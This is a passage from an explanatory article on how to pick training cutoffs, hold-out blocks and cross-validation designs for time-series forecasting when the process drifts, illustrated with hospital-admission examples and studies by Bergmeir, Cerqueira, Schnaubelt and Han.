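# Choosing a training cutoff and validation window for forecasting models when the data are changing

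## What a hold-out split is and what it tells a forecaster

A hold-out split divides past data into a part used to fit a forecasting model and a part kept back to test its predictions. Forecasters need this test because a model can fit past data closely and still predict badly, since a flexible model also fits chance patterns that will not recur. When data arrive in time order, the held-out part is usually the most recent stretch, which makes the test resemble the real task of predicting the future.

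Suppose a forecaster has 104 weekly counts of hospital admissions and must predict the next four weeks. The forecast origin is the date when the forecaster makes the forecast, here the end of week 104, and the forecaster may use only information available by then. The horizon is how far past the origin the forecast reaches, so it is one week for week 105 and four weeks for week 108.

To try out a model first, the forecaster goes back to an earlier date and treats everything after it as unknown. That date is the training cutoff, the last date whose data may enter the fitting of the model. The training window is the stretch of data that ends there; it need not reach back to week 1. After the cutoff comes the validation window, on which the forecaster compares models, or different settings of one model. A test window is a later stretch again, which the forecaster uses once, to estimate the error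 of the model already chosen. (Many papers call any held-out stretch a test set, so it is worth checking which of the two an author means.)

The cutoff and the origin are often the same, but they can differ. A forecaster may fit a model's parameters on data up to week 93 and then, at week 98, feed in the five newer counts as inputs without fitting the model again. This moves the origin to week 98 but leaves the cutoff at week 93. Refitting means training the chosen model again, with the validation data included, before it makes the real forecast.

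All of this assumes that the past resembles the future in some respect, and the strictest version of that assumption is stationarity. A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. Formally, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) put it in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values stays the same when the run shifts along the series:

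$$F(y_{t+\tau}, \dots, y_{t+n+\tau}) = F(y_t, \dots, y_{t+n}) \quad \text{for every shift } \tau \text{ and length } n.$$

Hospital admissions change every winter, but a regular seasonal pattern does little harm because the forecaster can estimate it and subtract it. Changes in the process that generates the data are harder to handle. They can be gradual (drift), such as a slow rise in immunity, or sudden (a break), such as a new rule about which patients count as admissions.

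### The last-block split

The simplest design that respects time order is last-block validation, a single split that holds out the end of the series. For $T$ observations and a held-out fraction $f$, the forecaster trains on

$$t = 1, \dots, \lfloor (1-f)\,T \rfloor$$

and scores the model on the rest, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With $T = 104$ and $f = 0.1$, $(1-f)T$ is 93.6, so the forecaster trains on weeks 1 to 93 and scores on the remaining 11. A tenth is a common convention; Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, takes last blocks of 10 and 30 percent as baselines. A forecaster who also wants a test window can apply the rule twice: weeks 94 to 104 become the test window, and the same rule on the first 93 weeks leaves 83 for training and 10 for validation.

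The 11 held-out weeks provide less evidence than they may seem to. A single four-week forecast from week 93 would use only weeks 94 to 97. If the forecaster instead moves the origin forward one week at a time, the block yields 11 forecasts at a horizon of one week but only 8 at a horizon of four, and those 8 overlap heavily. All of them also come from the same part of one year. Hewamalage and colleagues note more generally that errors from a single origin may reflect patterns peculiar to that period, such as Christmas sales in retail data.

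### Three uses of held-out data

Forecasters can use a score on held-out data to choose a model, to estimate how large its errors will be, or to test whether one model is really better than another. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) distinguishes the first two uses. Forecasters often use the same score for all three, although a split that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

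For choosing a model, only the ranking has to be right. Suppose model A will miss by an average of 20 admissions a week in future use and model B by 24, but the validation window falls in a turbulent wave that adds 10 to both errors. The scores are then 30 and 34, so the forecaster correctly picks A, but the score of 30 overestimates A's future error by 50%.

Estimation thus requires a validation window that resembles the period ahead, and a scored model that resembles the one that will go into service. If $\hat{L}$ is the error measured on held-out data and $L$ the error in later use, the expected squared miss splits into two parts:

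$$E\big[(\hat{L}-L)^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the average amount by which the measured error is too high or too low, and variance is the scatter around that average. Schnaubelt recommends low bias for assessing a model and low variance for selecting one. The example shows why, since a bias common to A and B cancels when the forecaster compares them, while scatter that affects them differently can reverse their order. Scatter is also the reason for a separate test window. If ten equally good models get slightly different validation scores by luck, the winner's score tends to understate the error they all share.

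Testing whether A beats B is the most demanding use, because the forecaster must know how much the gap between them would vary from one stretch of data to another. The usual tool is the Diebold–Mariano test, which averages the difference in error between the two models across forecasts and divides it by a standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring forecasts. Eight overlapping four-week forecasts from one block provide very little information for this test. Adding fifty states helps less than adding fifty independent trials would, because states in the same wave are not independent. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that the test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that depend on each other across locations or series.

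### Shuffled, rolling and blocked designs

Outside forecasting, the standard remedy for a small held-out sample is k-fold cross-validation. The analyst shuffles the observations, splits them into $k$ equal groups, holds out each group in turn while training on the others, and averages the $k$ scores. This uses every observation for both training and scoring. The method works well for photographs or unrelated patients, but its theoretical justification requires independent observations from one fixed distribution, and a time series usually violates both conditions.

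If the 104 weeks are shuffled into five groups and week 60 is held out, there is about a 96 percent chance that week 59 or week 61 is in the training data. Admissions change little from one week to the next, so a model can do well on week 60 by filling in a value between its neighbours. In a real forecast, the following week's data are not available. The shuffled score therefore measures how well the model fills gaps in a record, which is different from extending the record and often easier. If the process is drifting, shuffling also puts weeks from late in the drift into the training data, so the score doesn't show how badly the model would have done on weeks still to come. Some methods cannot run on shuffled data at all, because they step through a series in order and cannot handle the gaps.

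The objection doesn't always apply. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Bergmeir and co-authors that ordinary shuffled cross-validation is valid for a purely autoregressive model (one whose only inputs are the series' own recent values) if the series is stationary and the model's errors are uncorrelated. The forecaster can check the errors with a standard test. Stationarity is harder to check, and epidemics usually aren't stationary.

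Rolling-origin evaluation keeps the time order and still produces many forecasts. The forecaster might train on weeks 1 to 52, predict weeks 53 to 56 and score them, then move the origin (the last training week) to week 56, predict the next four weeks, and repeat until the origin reaches week 100. That makes 13 origins and 52 scored weeks, a full year. At each step the training window can grow or keep a fixed length by dropping its oldest weeks. However, the earliest scores come from models with half the data, fitted to conditions that may since have disappeared. The procedure is also called time series cross-validation and, in work on data streams, prequential evaluation.

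Blocked cross-validation is a compromise with the shuffled design. The forecaster cuts the series into contiguous blocks, say four of 26 weeks, and holds out each in turn while training on the other 78 weeks, including later ones. Only the weeks at the edges of a block have close neighbours in the training data, and the forecaster can discard a few weeks there to leave a gap. A gap can also separate the training and validation windows of a last-block split. Training on later data is still leakage, which is the use, in training or forecasting, of information that would not have been available at the forecast origin. Whether this leakage does harm depends on how much the process has changed. In experiments on real series, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019, *Evaluating time series forecasting models*) got their most accurate error estimates from designs that preserve time order.

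### Scoring a forecast that is a range

The examples so far have measured error in admissions, which suits a single-number forecast. A hospital planning its beds also needs to know how far off that number might be, and epidemic forecasters now usually publish ranges. An 80 percent interval, for instance, should contain the outcome four times in five. The usual score for such forecasts is the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better.

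Bracher and colleagues build it from the score of one interval. Let $l$ and $u$ be the ends of an interval that should miss the outcome $y$ with probability $\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0.2$ for an 80 percent interval. Its score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The forecaster pays for the width of the interval and pays a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty grows with the distance of the miss, and is steeper for intervals that promised greater certainty. The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median forecast $m$:

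$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Suppose the median forecast is 100 admissions, the 50 percent interval runs from 85 to 120 and the 80 percent interval from 70 to 150. Then 160 patients arrive. The 50 percent interval scores $35 + 4 \times 40 = 195$ and the 80 percent interval $80 + 10 \times 10 = 180$. With their weights of 0.25 and 0.1 they contribute 48.75 and 18, and the median contributes 30. The total is 96.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 38.7. For a forecast that is a single number the WIS is simply the absolute error, which allows a direct comparison:

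| Admissions observed | WIS of the forecast with ranges | WIS of a bare forecast of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 110 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 160 | 38.7 | 60 |

Including the ranges worsens the score somewhat when the median is exactly right and improves it a good deal when the median is far off. The score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

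The WIS is in the units of the data, so large states and busy weeks dominate any average. Bracher and colleagues defend this because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. When a validation window contains a winter peak, however, the WIS ranks models largely by how they handled the peak, and moving the cutoff by a few weeks can take the peak out of the window.

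### Forecast Hubs and the competition for recent data

Much of the evidence on epidemic forecasting comes from Forecast Hubs, platforms that collect weekly forecasts from many teams in one format. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe the American one in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020, and more than 90 teams contributed. For deaths, a full submission gives 23 quantiles, which are a median and the endpoints of 11 intervals. The Hub also publishes an ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, and a baseline that a useful model should beat, which projects the latest observed value forward with a range around it.

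Each forecast in the Hub has a time stamp, so anyone can verify that it was made before the outcome. A forecaster working from an archive has to recreate the conditions of forecasting before the outcome was known. Because health agencies revise their counts, this includes finding the right data vintage, which is the dataset exactly as it stood on the forecast date.

The Hub's organisers faced the forecaster's problem on a larger scale. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) developed ways of combining the teams' forecasts, using July 2020 to April 2021 as a validation window. They fixed a short list of methods by 3 May 2021 and scored those, unchanged, over a test window that ran until March 2022. For one of its ensembles, the Hub also ran a small validation exercise every week, selecting the ten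 models with the best WIS over the previous 12 weeks and weighting them by performance. Some models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, which made it hard to choose how far back to look. Scores over a long period would have reflected conditions that had passed, while scores over a short one would have reflected luck.

In a stationary series, any 11 weeks would be as informative as any other 11, and the forecaster would only have to decide how many to hold out. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) caution in *Forecasting*, a survey of the field, that hold-out methods often assume such an unchanging process. Once the process drifts, the newest weeks are the most valuable for both training and validation, because they are closest to the conditions being forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues favour a validation set at the end of the series when change is gradual,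 since those weeks may already show the change.

A forecaster with 104 weeks of data cannot train a model on the most recent weeks and also use them to test it. Holding out weeks 94 to 104 shows how the model performs under recent conditions, but only when it has been trained on earlier ones. If used unchanged, that model would forecast week 105 with parameters fitted to data that ended 12 weeks earlier. A shorter validation window lets the model train on more recent data, but its score is then based on only a few weeks. Refitting on all 104 weeks recovers the lost training data but leaves no held-out weeks on which to score the refitted model.

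## How well the last block predicts future error, compared with other splits

A forecaster who holds out weeks 94 to 104 cannot yet know whether the score on those weeks will match the error from week 105 onwards. Researchers can check this on series whose later values are known. They set aside the end of a long series as a test window to stand in for the future. They use the remaining data to estimate a model's error with each split design, such as a last block, shuffled cross-validation or rolling origins. They then refit the model on all the remaining data, score it on the test window, and record the difference between each estimate $\hat{L}$ and the actual error $L$.

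To test a validation design on the hospital series, researchers would hide weeks 84 to 104, estimate the forecast error from the first 83 weeks, and compare that estimate with the actual error on the hidden weeks. One series gives only one such comparison per design, and the result could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many series.

### One forecast origin or several

Tashman (2000) reviewed how forecasters ran out-of-sample tests and found that they had never formally analysed the choices involved. For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling the origin forward, re-estimating the model at each step and using several test periods. Few forecasting programs at the time supported such tests adequately.

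Bergmeir (2013) points out in *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* that a single fixed origin gives only one forecast per horizon, so there are no forecasts from other origins to average out the peculiarities of that date.

The benefit of more origins depends on how closely their errors are related. If the score from one origin has variance $\sigma^2$ and the scores from any two origins have correlation $\rho$, the average over $k$ origins has variance

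$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big).$$

With ten origins and a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls to 19% of its single-origin value. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 55%, and no number of origins would bring it below 50%. Ten consecutive weeks in one epidemic wave are therefore much less useful than ten dates spread over two years, unless drift has made the older dates irrelevant.

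### The case for cross-validation

Cross-validation averages over more of the data, since every observation is held out at some point. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, tested whether its theoretical flaws cause problems in practice. They compared six procedures, some using cross-validation and others using the end of the series, with four forecasting methods on simulated and real data. For each series and method, they divided the error on later data by the estimated error. These ratios would tend to exceed one if cross-validation were too optimistic.

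They found no such tendency. The ratios showed some bias, but it depended more on the error measure than on the split. Cross-validation also gave estimates with less spread and fewer outliers than the last block did. Bergmeir and Benítez recommended making blocked cross-validation the standard procedure, because it uses all the data and keeps most held-out points away from their neighbours in the training set. In the thesis, Bergmeir limits the recommendation to purely autoregressive models of stationary series.

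The gain in precision matters most when the score is coarse. In *On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation* (2014), Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez studied forecasts of whether a series will rise or fall. Each forecast is either right or wrong, so two models can easily tie at seven correct over 11 held-out weeks. In an application to UK interest rates, the last block could fail to separate similar models that cross-validation could tell apart.

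*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) gives the theory behind the earlier result that even shuffled cross-validation can be valid for autoregressive models. Training on the weeks around a held-out week gives the model an unfair advantage only if those weeks carry information about the part of the held-out value that the model's inputs don't explain. If the inputs include every past value that matters, the model's errors are uncorrelated and the neighbouring weeks don't help. For example, if each value depends on the previous three, a model that uses the previous five meets this condition, but a model that uses only the previous one does not. In the paper's simulations on stationary series of 200 values, cross-validation gave more accurate error estimates than holding out the last block, as long as the model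 was correctly specified.

Software can check the condition. Caceres and Hyndman, in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, document a function that runs the cross-validation together with a Ljung–Box test for correlation left in the model's errors. They advise against using the cross-validated score if the test finds correlation, because the score may then be too low. The test cannot detect whether the process will change after the last observation.

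Cerqueira and colleagues raised two objections to this line of work. The comparisons averaged cross-validation results over many splits but used only one split for the hold-out method, so they partly measured the benefit of averaging. They also used stationary series, most of them artificial, in which no part of the record is more relevant to the future than any other.

### Tests on 174 real series

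In the 2019 version of their study, Cerqueira and colleagues tested 62 real series, half of them stationary. The enlarged version, published in 2020, used 174 series from fields including finance, energy, physics and meteorology, each with at least 500 observations. Using a statistical test for changes in a series' mean, variance or autocorrelation, they classed 97 as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. They applied 11 split designs to three learners (a rule-based regression, a random forest and a penalised linear model), estimating each learner's error on the first 70% of a series and measuring it on the last 30%. They then ranked the designs on each series by how far the estimated error was from the measured error.

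Blocked cross-validation had the best average rank on the stationary series. On the others, a hold-out repeated over several periods ranked best. This method picks ten cutoffs at random. For each, it trains on the window just before the cutoff, which covers 60% of the available data, and scores the next 10%. Every cutoff needs that much history before it, so all ten validation windows lie in the most recent 40% of the data, and the method averages error over several periods while favoring recent conditions.

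Blocked cross-validation still came next on the non-stationary series, and shuffled cross-validation came last. A single last block did worse than repeated hold-out in both groups, which supports Tashman's advice. Repeated hold-out also kept its lead on the non-stationary series in a statistical comparison that treated differences of less than 2.5% as ties.

The results for shuffled cross-validation are less consistent. In the 2019 version it ranked first on the 31 stationary series, but in the 2020 version it was among the worst on 97. Repeated hold-out had an advantage on non-stationary series in both versions. But ranks varied widely from series to series, and no design was reliably best. Ranks also don't show how large the misses were, so a design could come first by a trivial margin.

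Most designs in the 2020 study overestimated the later error. This is expected if the process is stable, because the model behind the estimate has less training data than the refitted one. Shuffled cross-validation and schemes that retrain the model after every observation tended to underestimate the error. The retraining schemes probably did so because they score a model that is always up to date, while the model in the test window had to forecast 30% of the series without refitting.

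The ranking of the designs changed little with the length of the series. The researchers cut 90 of the series to 1,000 observations and repeated the comparison with increasing amounts of data, starting from 100 observations.

### Simulated series with controlled drift

Nobody knows how strongly the process behind a real series was changing, so Schnaubelt simulated series with known drift. In the main experiment, each process generated 1,000 series of 10,000 points, with the last 2,000 points as the test window. The experiment compared eight validation designs: last blocks of 10 and 30 percent, three forms of cross-validation (random, blocked, and blocked with gaps), and three forms of forward validation, in which the validation data always come after the training data. Every design except the two last-block designs used ten splits.

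The simulated series are autoregressive, so each value depends on the values just before it. In the simplest case, each value depends only on the previous one, through a single coefficient $\varphi$. If $\varphi = 0.8$ and one week has 100 more admissions than usual, the next week tends to have 80 more than usual. Schnaubelt made the coefficients change in several ways. He measured a model's error as the fraction of variance it left unexplained, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for forecasts no better than the mean.

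The table gives the average squared difference, multiplied by 100, between estimated and later error for a linear model. Lower values mean the split gave a better estimate.

| How the coefficients behave | Last 10% | Last 30% | Random cross-validation | Rolling origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (stationary) | 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Linear decline of 10% | 0.119 | 0.088 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
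| Periodic rise and fall | 0.487 | 0.428 | 0.277 | 0.339 |
| Random jumps | 0.727 | 0.977 | 1.792 | 0.894 |

Dividing these figures by 100 and taking the square root puts them on the original scale. With jumping coefficients, random cross-validation's estimates of future error were typically off by 0.13 and the 10 percent block's by 0.09, on a scale where a useless forecast has an error of 1. Random cross-validation is the best of the four when the process is stationary and the worst when it jumps or declines.

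In the "rolling origin" scheme, Schnaubelt scored the model at each of the ten origins on all the remaining data, not only on the next few points. The latest observations therefore count at every origin, and the last 6% of the data receives about 29% of the total weight. Schnaubelt's growing-window scheme, which scores only the next block, is closer to the usual rolling-origin procedure. With jumping coefficients, its squared error was 1.257, better than random cross-validation but worse than either last block.

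### Why the ranking changes

Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model with one coefficient. Let $u$ be time as a fraction of the series, from 0 to 1. The forecaster trains on a window of width $b$ centred at $u_{\text{tr}}$, obtains an estimate $\hat\varphi$, and uses it to forecast at a later time $u_{\text{val}}$. The share of variance that the model explains there, known as $R^2$, is

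$$R^2 = \varphi(u_{\text{val}})^2 - \big(\varphi(u_{\text{val}})-\hat\varphi\big)^2.$$

A perfectly known coefficient would earn $\varphi(u_{\text{val}})^2$, and any mistake in the coefficient costs its square. The mistake has two sources, because the coefficient has moved since the training window and because the forecaster estimated it from limited data. Averaging over possible training samples separates them:

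$$R^2 \approx \varphi(u_{\text{val}})^2 - \left(\varphi(u_{\text{val}})-\varphi(u_{\text{tr}})+\frac{b^2}{24}\,\mu(u_{\text{tr}})\right)^2 - \frac{1-\varphi(u_{\text{tr}})^2}{bT}.$$

The first term is the best attainable score at the validation date. If the series has become noisier relative to its predictable part, this score falls for every model.

The second term is the loss from change between the training and validation dates. It grows with the distance between the two coefficients, and collecting more observations over the same period does not reduce it. The part containing $\mu$ corrects for change in the coefficient within the training window, and it grows with the square of the window's width.

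The third term is the loss from limited data. It is inversely proportional to $bT$, the number of training observations.

Suppose the coefficient declines steadily from 0.80 to 0.72 over 10,000 points. Leaving out the correction for change within the training window, the approximation gives the following scores:

| What the forecaster scores | Best attainable | Loss from change | Loss from limited data | Expected $R^2$ |
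|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted model on the test window | 0.530 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | 0.528 |
| Last 10% block | 0.546 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.545 |
| Last 30% block | 0.556 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.555 |
| Random cross-validation | 0.590 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.590 |

All three designs underestimate future error, by 0.017, 0.026 and 0.061 respectively. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first term. Random cross-validation is too optimistic here mainly because it averages over a past that was easier to predict, and only slightly because its training data surround the validation points. The average errors in Schnaubelt's simulations were in similar proportions but about half as large (0.008, 0.015 and 0.032), because the coefficients there started from random values.

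For the stationary row of the main table, the approximation is little help. Nothing changes over time, and the 10 percent block and ten-fold cross-validation both train on 7,200 points, so all three terms are the same for both. What differs is the number of points scored, 800 for the block and 8,000 for cross-validation. The later error is itself an average over only 2,000 points. If each point contributes independent noise, the squared miss should be proportional to

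$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{scored}}}+\frac{1}{2000}.$$

This calculation predicts that the 10 percent block will have 2.8 times the squared error of cross-validation, and the 30 percent block about 1.5 times. Both ratios match the table. The calculation also implies that four-fifths of cross-validation's squared error comes from chance variation in the test window, which no split could have removed.

In the periodic row, the coefficients return to earlier values. The last block may cover an unusual part of the cycle, so the full record represents the future better, and random cross-validation again predicts future error more accurately than the last block does. An epidemic forecaster has a similar problem when the last block contains only summer weeks.

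When coefficients jump, the last block predicts future error better than the other splits because the recent past is the best available guide to the next period. The jumps made some series easier to predict and others harder, so overestimates and underestimates of the error nearly cancelled on average, but a forecaster with only one series would still get an estimate that was far off in an unknown direction. Schnaubelt's jumps were also small and frequent, about 100 per series, so they resemble an irregular drift more than the single large break that a new variant or reporting rule can cause.

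Other kinds of change gave different results. When the average level of the series jumped, random cross-validation was again the worst design, with a squared error of 2.60, but blocked cross-validation (1.13) nearly matched the 10 percent block (1.09). When only the amount of noise changed, cross-validation beat the last blocks. That result depends on the error measure, the unexplained fraction of variance, which adjusts for the scale of the series. The WIS does not adjust for scale, so a noisier future would make a past score too optimistic even if the model fitted equally well.

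Schnaubelt also tested the designs on real data, predicting whether a stock in the S&P 500 index would beat the day's median return. Across 1,000 samples of about five years each, every design understated the error rate on average. For a random forest, random cross-validation understated it by 0.89 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for the 10% block and 0.17 for rolling origins. Such models are typically right only about 54% of the time, so 0.89 points is more than a fifth of their advantage over guessing.

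### Ten percent or thirty percent

The last 30 percent of the data predicted future error better than the last 10 percent in three of the four rows of the main table, and it had the better average rank across all the simulated processes with drift. The 10 percent block did better when the coefficients or the level of the series jumped or wandered at random. The larger block has three times as many scored points, but they come from older conditions and test a model trained on less data. The smaller block is therefore preferable only if change is strong enough to outweigh the extra noise from scoring fewer points.

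Schnaubelt measured roughly where that happens by varying the size of the linear decline. Below a total decline of about 6%, all the designs except the last block performed similarly. Between 6% and 18%, forward validation with several origins gave the best estimates. Above 18%, the 10% block was best. These thresholds are for 10,000 observations and one kind of drift, so they cannot simply be applied to an epidemic.

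The best design also depends on the length of the series. With the decline fixed at 10%, cross-validation (especially the blocked form) was the most accurate for series shorter than about 2,000 points, and the last block was the most accurate for very long ones. This is compatible with the stable rankings in the 2020 study of real series, because that study stopped at 1,000 observations, below the point where Schnaubelt's ranking changes.

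The two experiments also lengthened their series differently. Schnaubelt added observations but kept the total amount of change the same, as if a hospital had switched from weekly to hourly counts. In the real series, more observations covered a longer period, which allowed more time for change, as happens when a forecaster waits another year for data.

The hospital forecaster's series of 104 weekly counts is shorter than any in these two studies, except at the earliest steps of the sample-size test. In the declining-coefficient example, the first 80% of 104 observations is 83, and the loss from limited data rises to 0.005, three times the loss from change. A 10% block of those 83 weeks would contain only eight or nine weeks, so if the drift is mild, blocked cross-validation or several origins should estimate error better than the last block alone. If conditions have changed a lot, neither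 the older weeks nor the few recent ones give a reliable estimate. The forecaster may not be able to tell which case applies, because a stationarity test can easily miss a change in so short a series.

The evidence has other limits for epidemic work. All of these comparisons were published between 2012 and 2020 and mostly used linear regressions, decision trees and small neural networks, so they provide no direct evidence about large pretrained forecasting models. Both the 2020 study and Schnaubelt's simulations forecast only one step ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead have fewer separate outcomes to score, and the process has more time to change before each outcome.

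### Estimating an error and choosing a model

As explained earlier, low bias matters most for estimating an error and low variance for choosing a model. For the linear decline, Schnaubelt's squared estimation errors divide into squared bias and variance as follows, again multiplied by 100:

| Split | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10% | 0.007 | 0.112 | 0.119 |
| Last 30% | 0.021 | 0.066 | 0.088 |
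| Random cross-validation | 0.102 | 0.088 | 0.190 |
| Rolling origin | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.085 |

The 10 percent block gives the least biased estimates of future error here, but they vary so much that rolling origins are more accurate for a single estimate, and the most accurate overall. The block's low bias helps mainly when the forecaster can average the estimates over many similar series.

Judged by variance alone, rolling origins do best, and random cross-validation does better than its total error suggests. But when comparing two models, ignoring the bias is safe only if it affects both equally. A flexible model can gain more than a simple one from having neighbouring weeks in its training data, and shuffling then favours it. In the stock market test, random cross-validation understated the random forest's error by 0.89 points but the linear model's by only 0.50.

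The variance of a single model's score can also mislead, because the choice depends on the difference between two scores:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{L}_A-\hat{L}_B)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat{L}_A)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat{L}_B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{L}_A,\hat{L}_B).$$

Suppose the scores of models A and B each have a standard deviation of 10 admissions. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 14 if they are uncorrelated, but only 4.5 if their correlation is 0.9 because the same weeks are hard for both models. Much of the variance in the simulations with jumping coefficients probably comes from changes in the best attainable score, which would raise or lower both models' scores together. Neither Schnaubelt nor Cerqueira and colleagues measured how often each split picked the better model, so their rankings are stronger evidence about how well each split estimates error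 than about how well it selects models.

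## How much recent data to reserve for validation

In Schnaubelt's simulations, whether a 10 or a 30 percent validation block better predicted future error depended on how the process was changing. A short validation window gives a noisy score because it averages few errors, while a long one gives a steadier score that partly reflects conditions that no longer hold. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) bound the combined error from noise and outdated conditions, and use that bound to choose the window from the data.

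Take a model that is already fitted, and let $\mu_j$ be its expected loss in week $j$, where the loss can be any error measure, such as the absolute error in admissions. The forecaster wants $\mu_t$, the expected loss under the conditions of the latest week, and estimates it by $\hat\mu_k$, the average observed loss over the last $k$ weeks. If $\bar\mu_k$ is the average of the true expected losses over those weeks, then

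$$|\hat\mu_k-\mu_t| \;\le\; |\hat\mu_k-\bar\mu_k| + |\bar\mu_k-\mu_t|.$$

The first part is sampling noise. The second is the cost of old data, and it cannot exceed the largest difference between $\mu_t$ and the expected loss in any week of the window, because an average is never further from a point than its most distant member. For the noise, Han and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities. If the window contains $n$ losses with average variance $\sigma^2$, all within a range of width $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

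$$|\hat\mu_k-\mu_t| \;\le\; \max_{j\,\text{in window}}|\mu_j-\mu_t| \;+\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \frac{2M\log(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

Lengthening the window can only increase the drift term, but it reduces the noise terms by adding observations. At 95 percent confidence, the noise terms are about $2.7\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and $2.5\,M/n$. With 14 weekly losses ($n$), a standard deviation ($\sigma$) of 10 admissions and a range ($M$) of 100, they are about 7 and 18 admissions. In small samples, then, most of the bound allows for rare extreme losses that may not appear in the window.

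### The best window when drift is bounded

The formula gives a definite window length if the expected loss changes by at most $D$ from one week to the next. The oldest week in the window is $k-1$ weeks before the latest, so the drift term is at most $(k-1)D$. With one loss per week, measured in units of its own standard deviation, and ignoring constants and the term in $M$, the forecaster has to minimise

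$$(k-1)D+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Setting the derivative $D-\tfrac12 k^{-3/2}$ to zero gives $k=(2D)^{-2/3}$.

| Drift per week, $D$ | Best window (weeks) | Drift term | Noise term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

If the hospital forecaster's weekly errors have a standard deviation of 10 admissions, the middle row corresponds to an average error that grows by 0.1 admissions a week, or about five a year. If drift is ten times faster, the best window shrinks to just over a fifth of its length and the remaining error roughly doubles.

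These lengths are only order-of-magnitude guides. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every week in the window is as out of date as the oldest. Under steady drift in one direction, the average is out of date by only half that amount, and minimising the expected squared error for $D=0.01$ gives a window of about 27 weeks instead of 14. The exact length matters little, because the bound changes slowly near its minimum. For the same drift, a window of 7 weeks raises the bound by 10 percent and one of 28 weeks raises it by 16 percent.

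The bound also concerns the latest week, while the forecaster cares about weeks that have not happened yet. Over a horizon of $h$ weeks the expected loss can move by a further $hD$, so the bound becomes

$$(k-1)D+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}+hD.$$

The new term does not contain $k$, so the best window stays the same and changing the window does not reduce the extra error. For a four-week horizon, the term adds at most 0.04 (a tenth of the previous total) when $D=0.01$ and at most 0.4 (half the previous total) when $D=0.1$.

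### Letting the data choose the window

A forecaster rarely knows $D$, and real drift is usually less regular, so the adaptive algorithm of Han and colleagues estimates both sources of error from the observed losses. It computes the average loss $\hat\mu_k$ for every window length, from the latest period alone to the whole record. It then calculates a noise allowance $\hat\psi_k$ for each window, which is the noise part of the bound with the sample variance in place of the unknown $\sigma^2$ and a larger multiple of $M$.

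To detect drift, the algorithm compares each window with all the shorter ones inside it. If conditions have been constant, the averages over 64 weeks and over the last 4 should differ only by noise. Any gap larger than the two noise allowances together counts as evidence that the older weeks are out of date:

$$\hat\phi_k=\max_{i\le k}\Big(|\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_i|-\hat\psi_k-\hat\psi_i\Big)_+ ,$$

where the subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. The algorithm then picks the window with the smallest total $\hat\phi_k+\hat\psi_k$.

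Suppose, for simplicity, that the hospital forecaster considers only three windows:

| Window | Average loss | Noise allowance | Estimated drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 30 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 16 weeks | 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 weeks | 12 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The 16-week average is 8 below the 4-week average, which is within their combined allowance of 12, so the algorithm treats the gap as noise. The 64-week average is 18 below the 4-week average, which exceeds their combined allowance of 10. The algorithm therefore picks 16 weeks and estimates the loss at 22. If the last four weeks mark a real deterioration, that estimate is too low, and the algorithm will detect the change only after more bad weeks.

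Han and colleagues prove that, as long as the noise allowances hold, the error of the chosen estimate is at most three times the smallest total of drift and noise allowance for any window. If a reporting rule changed 20 weeks ago and nothing has changed since, the algorithm does as well, up to a logarithmic factor, as a forecaster who knew the date of the change.

### Comparing models directly

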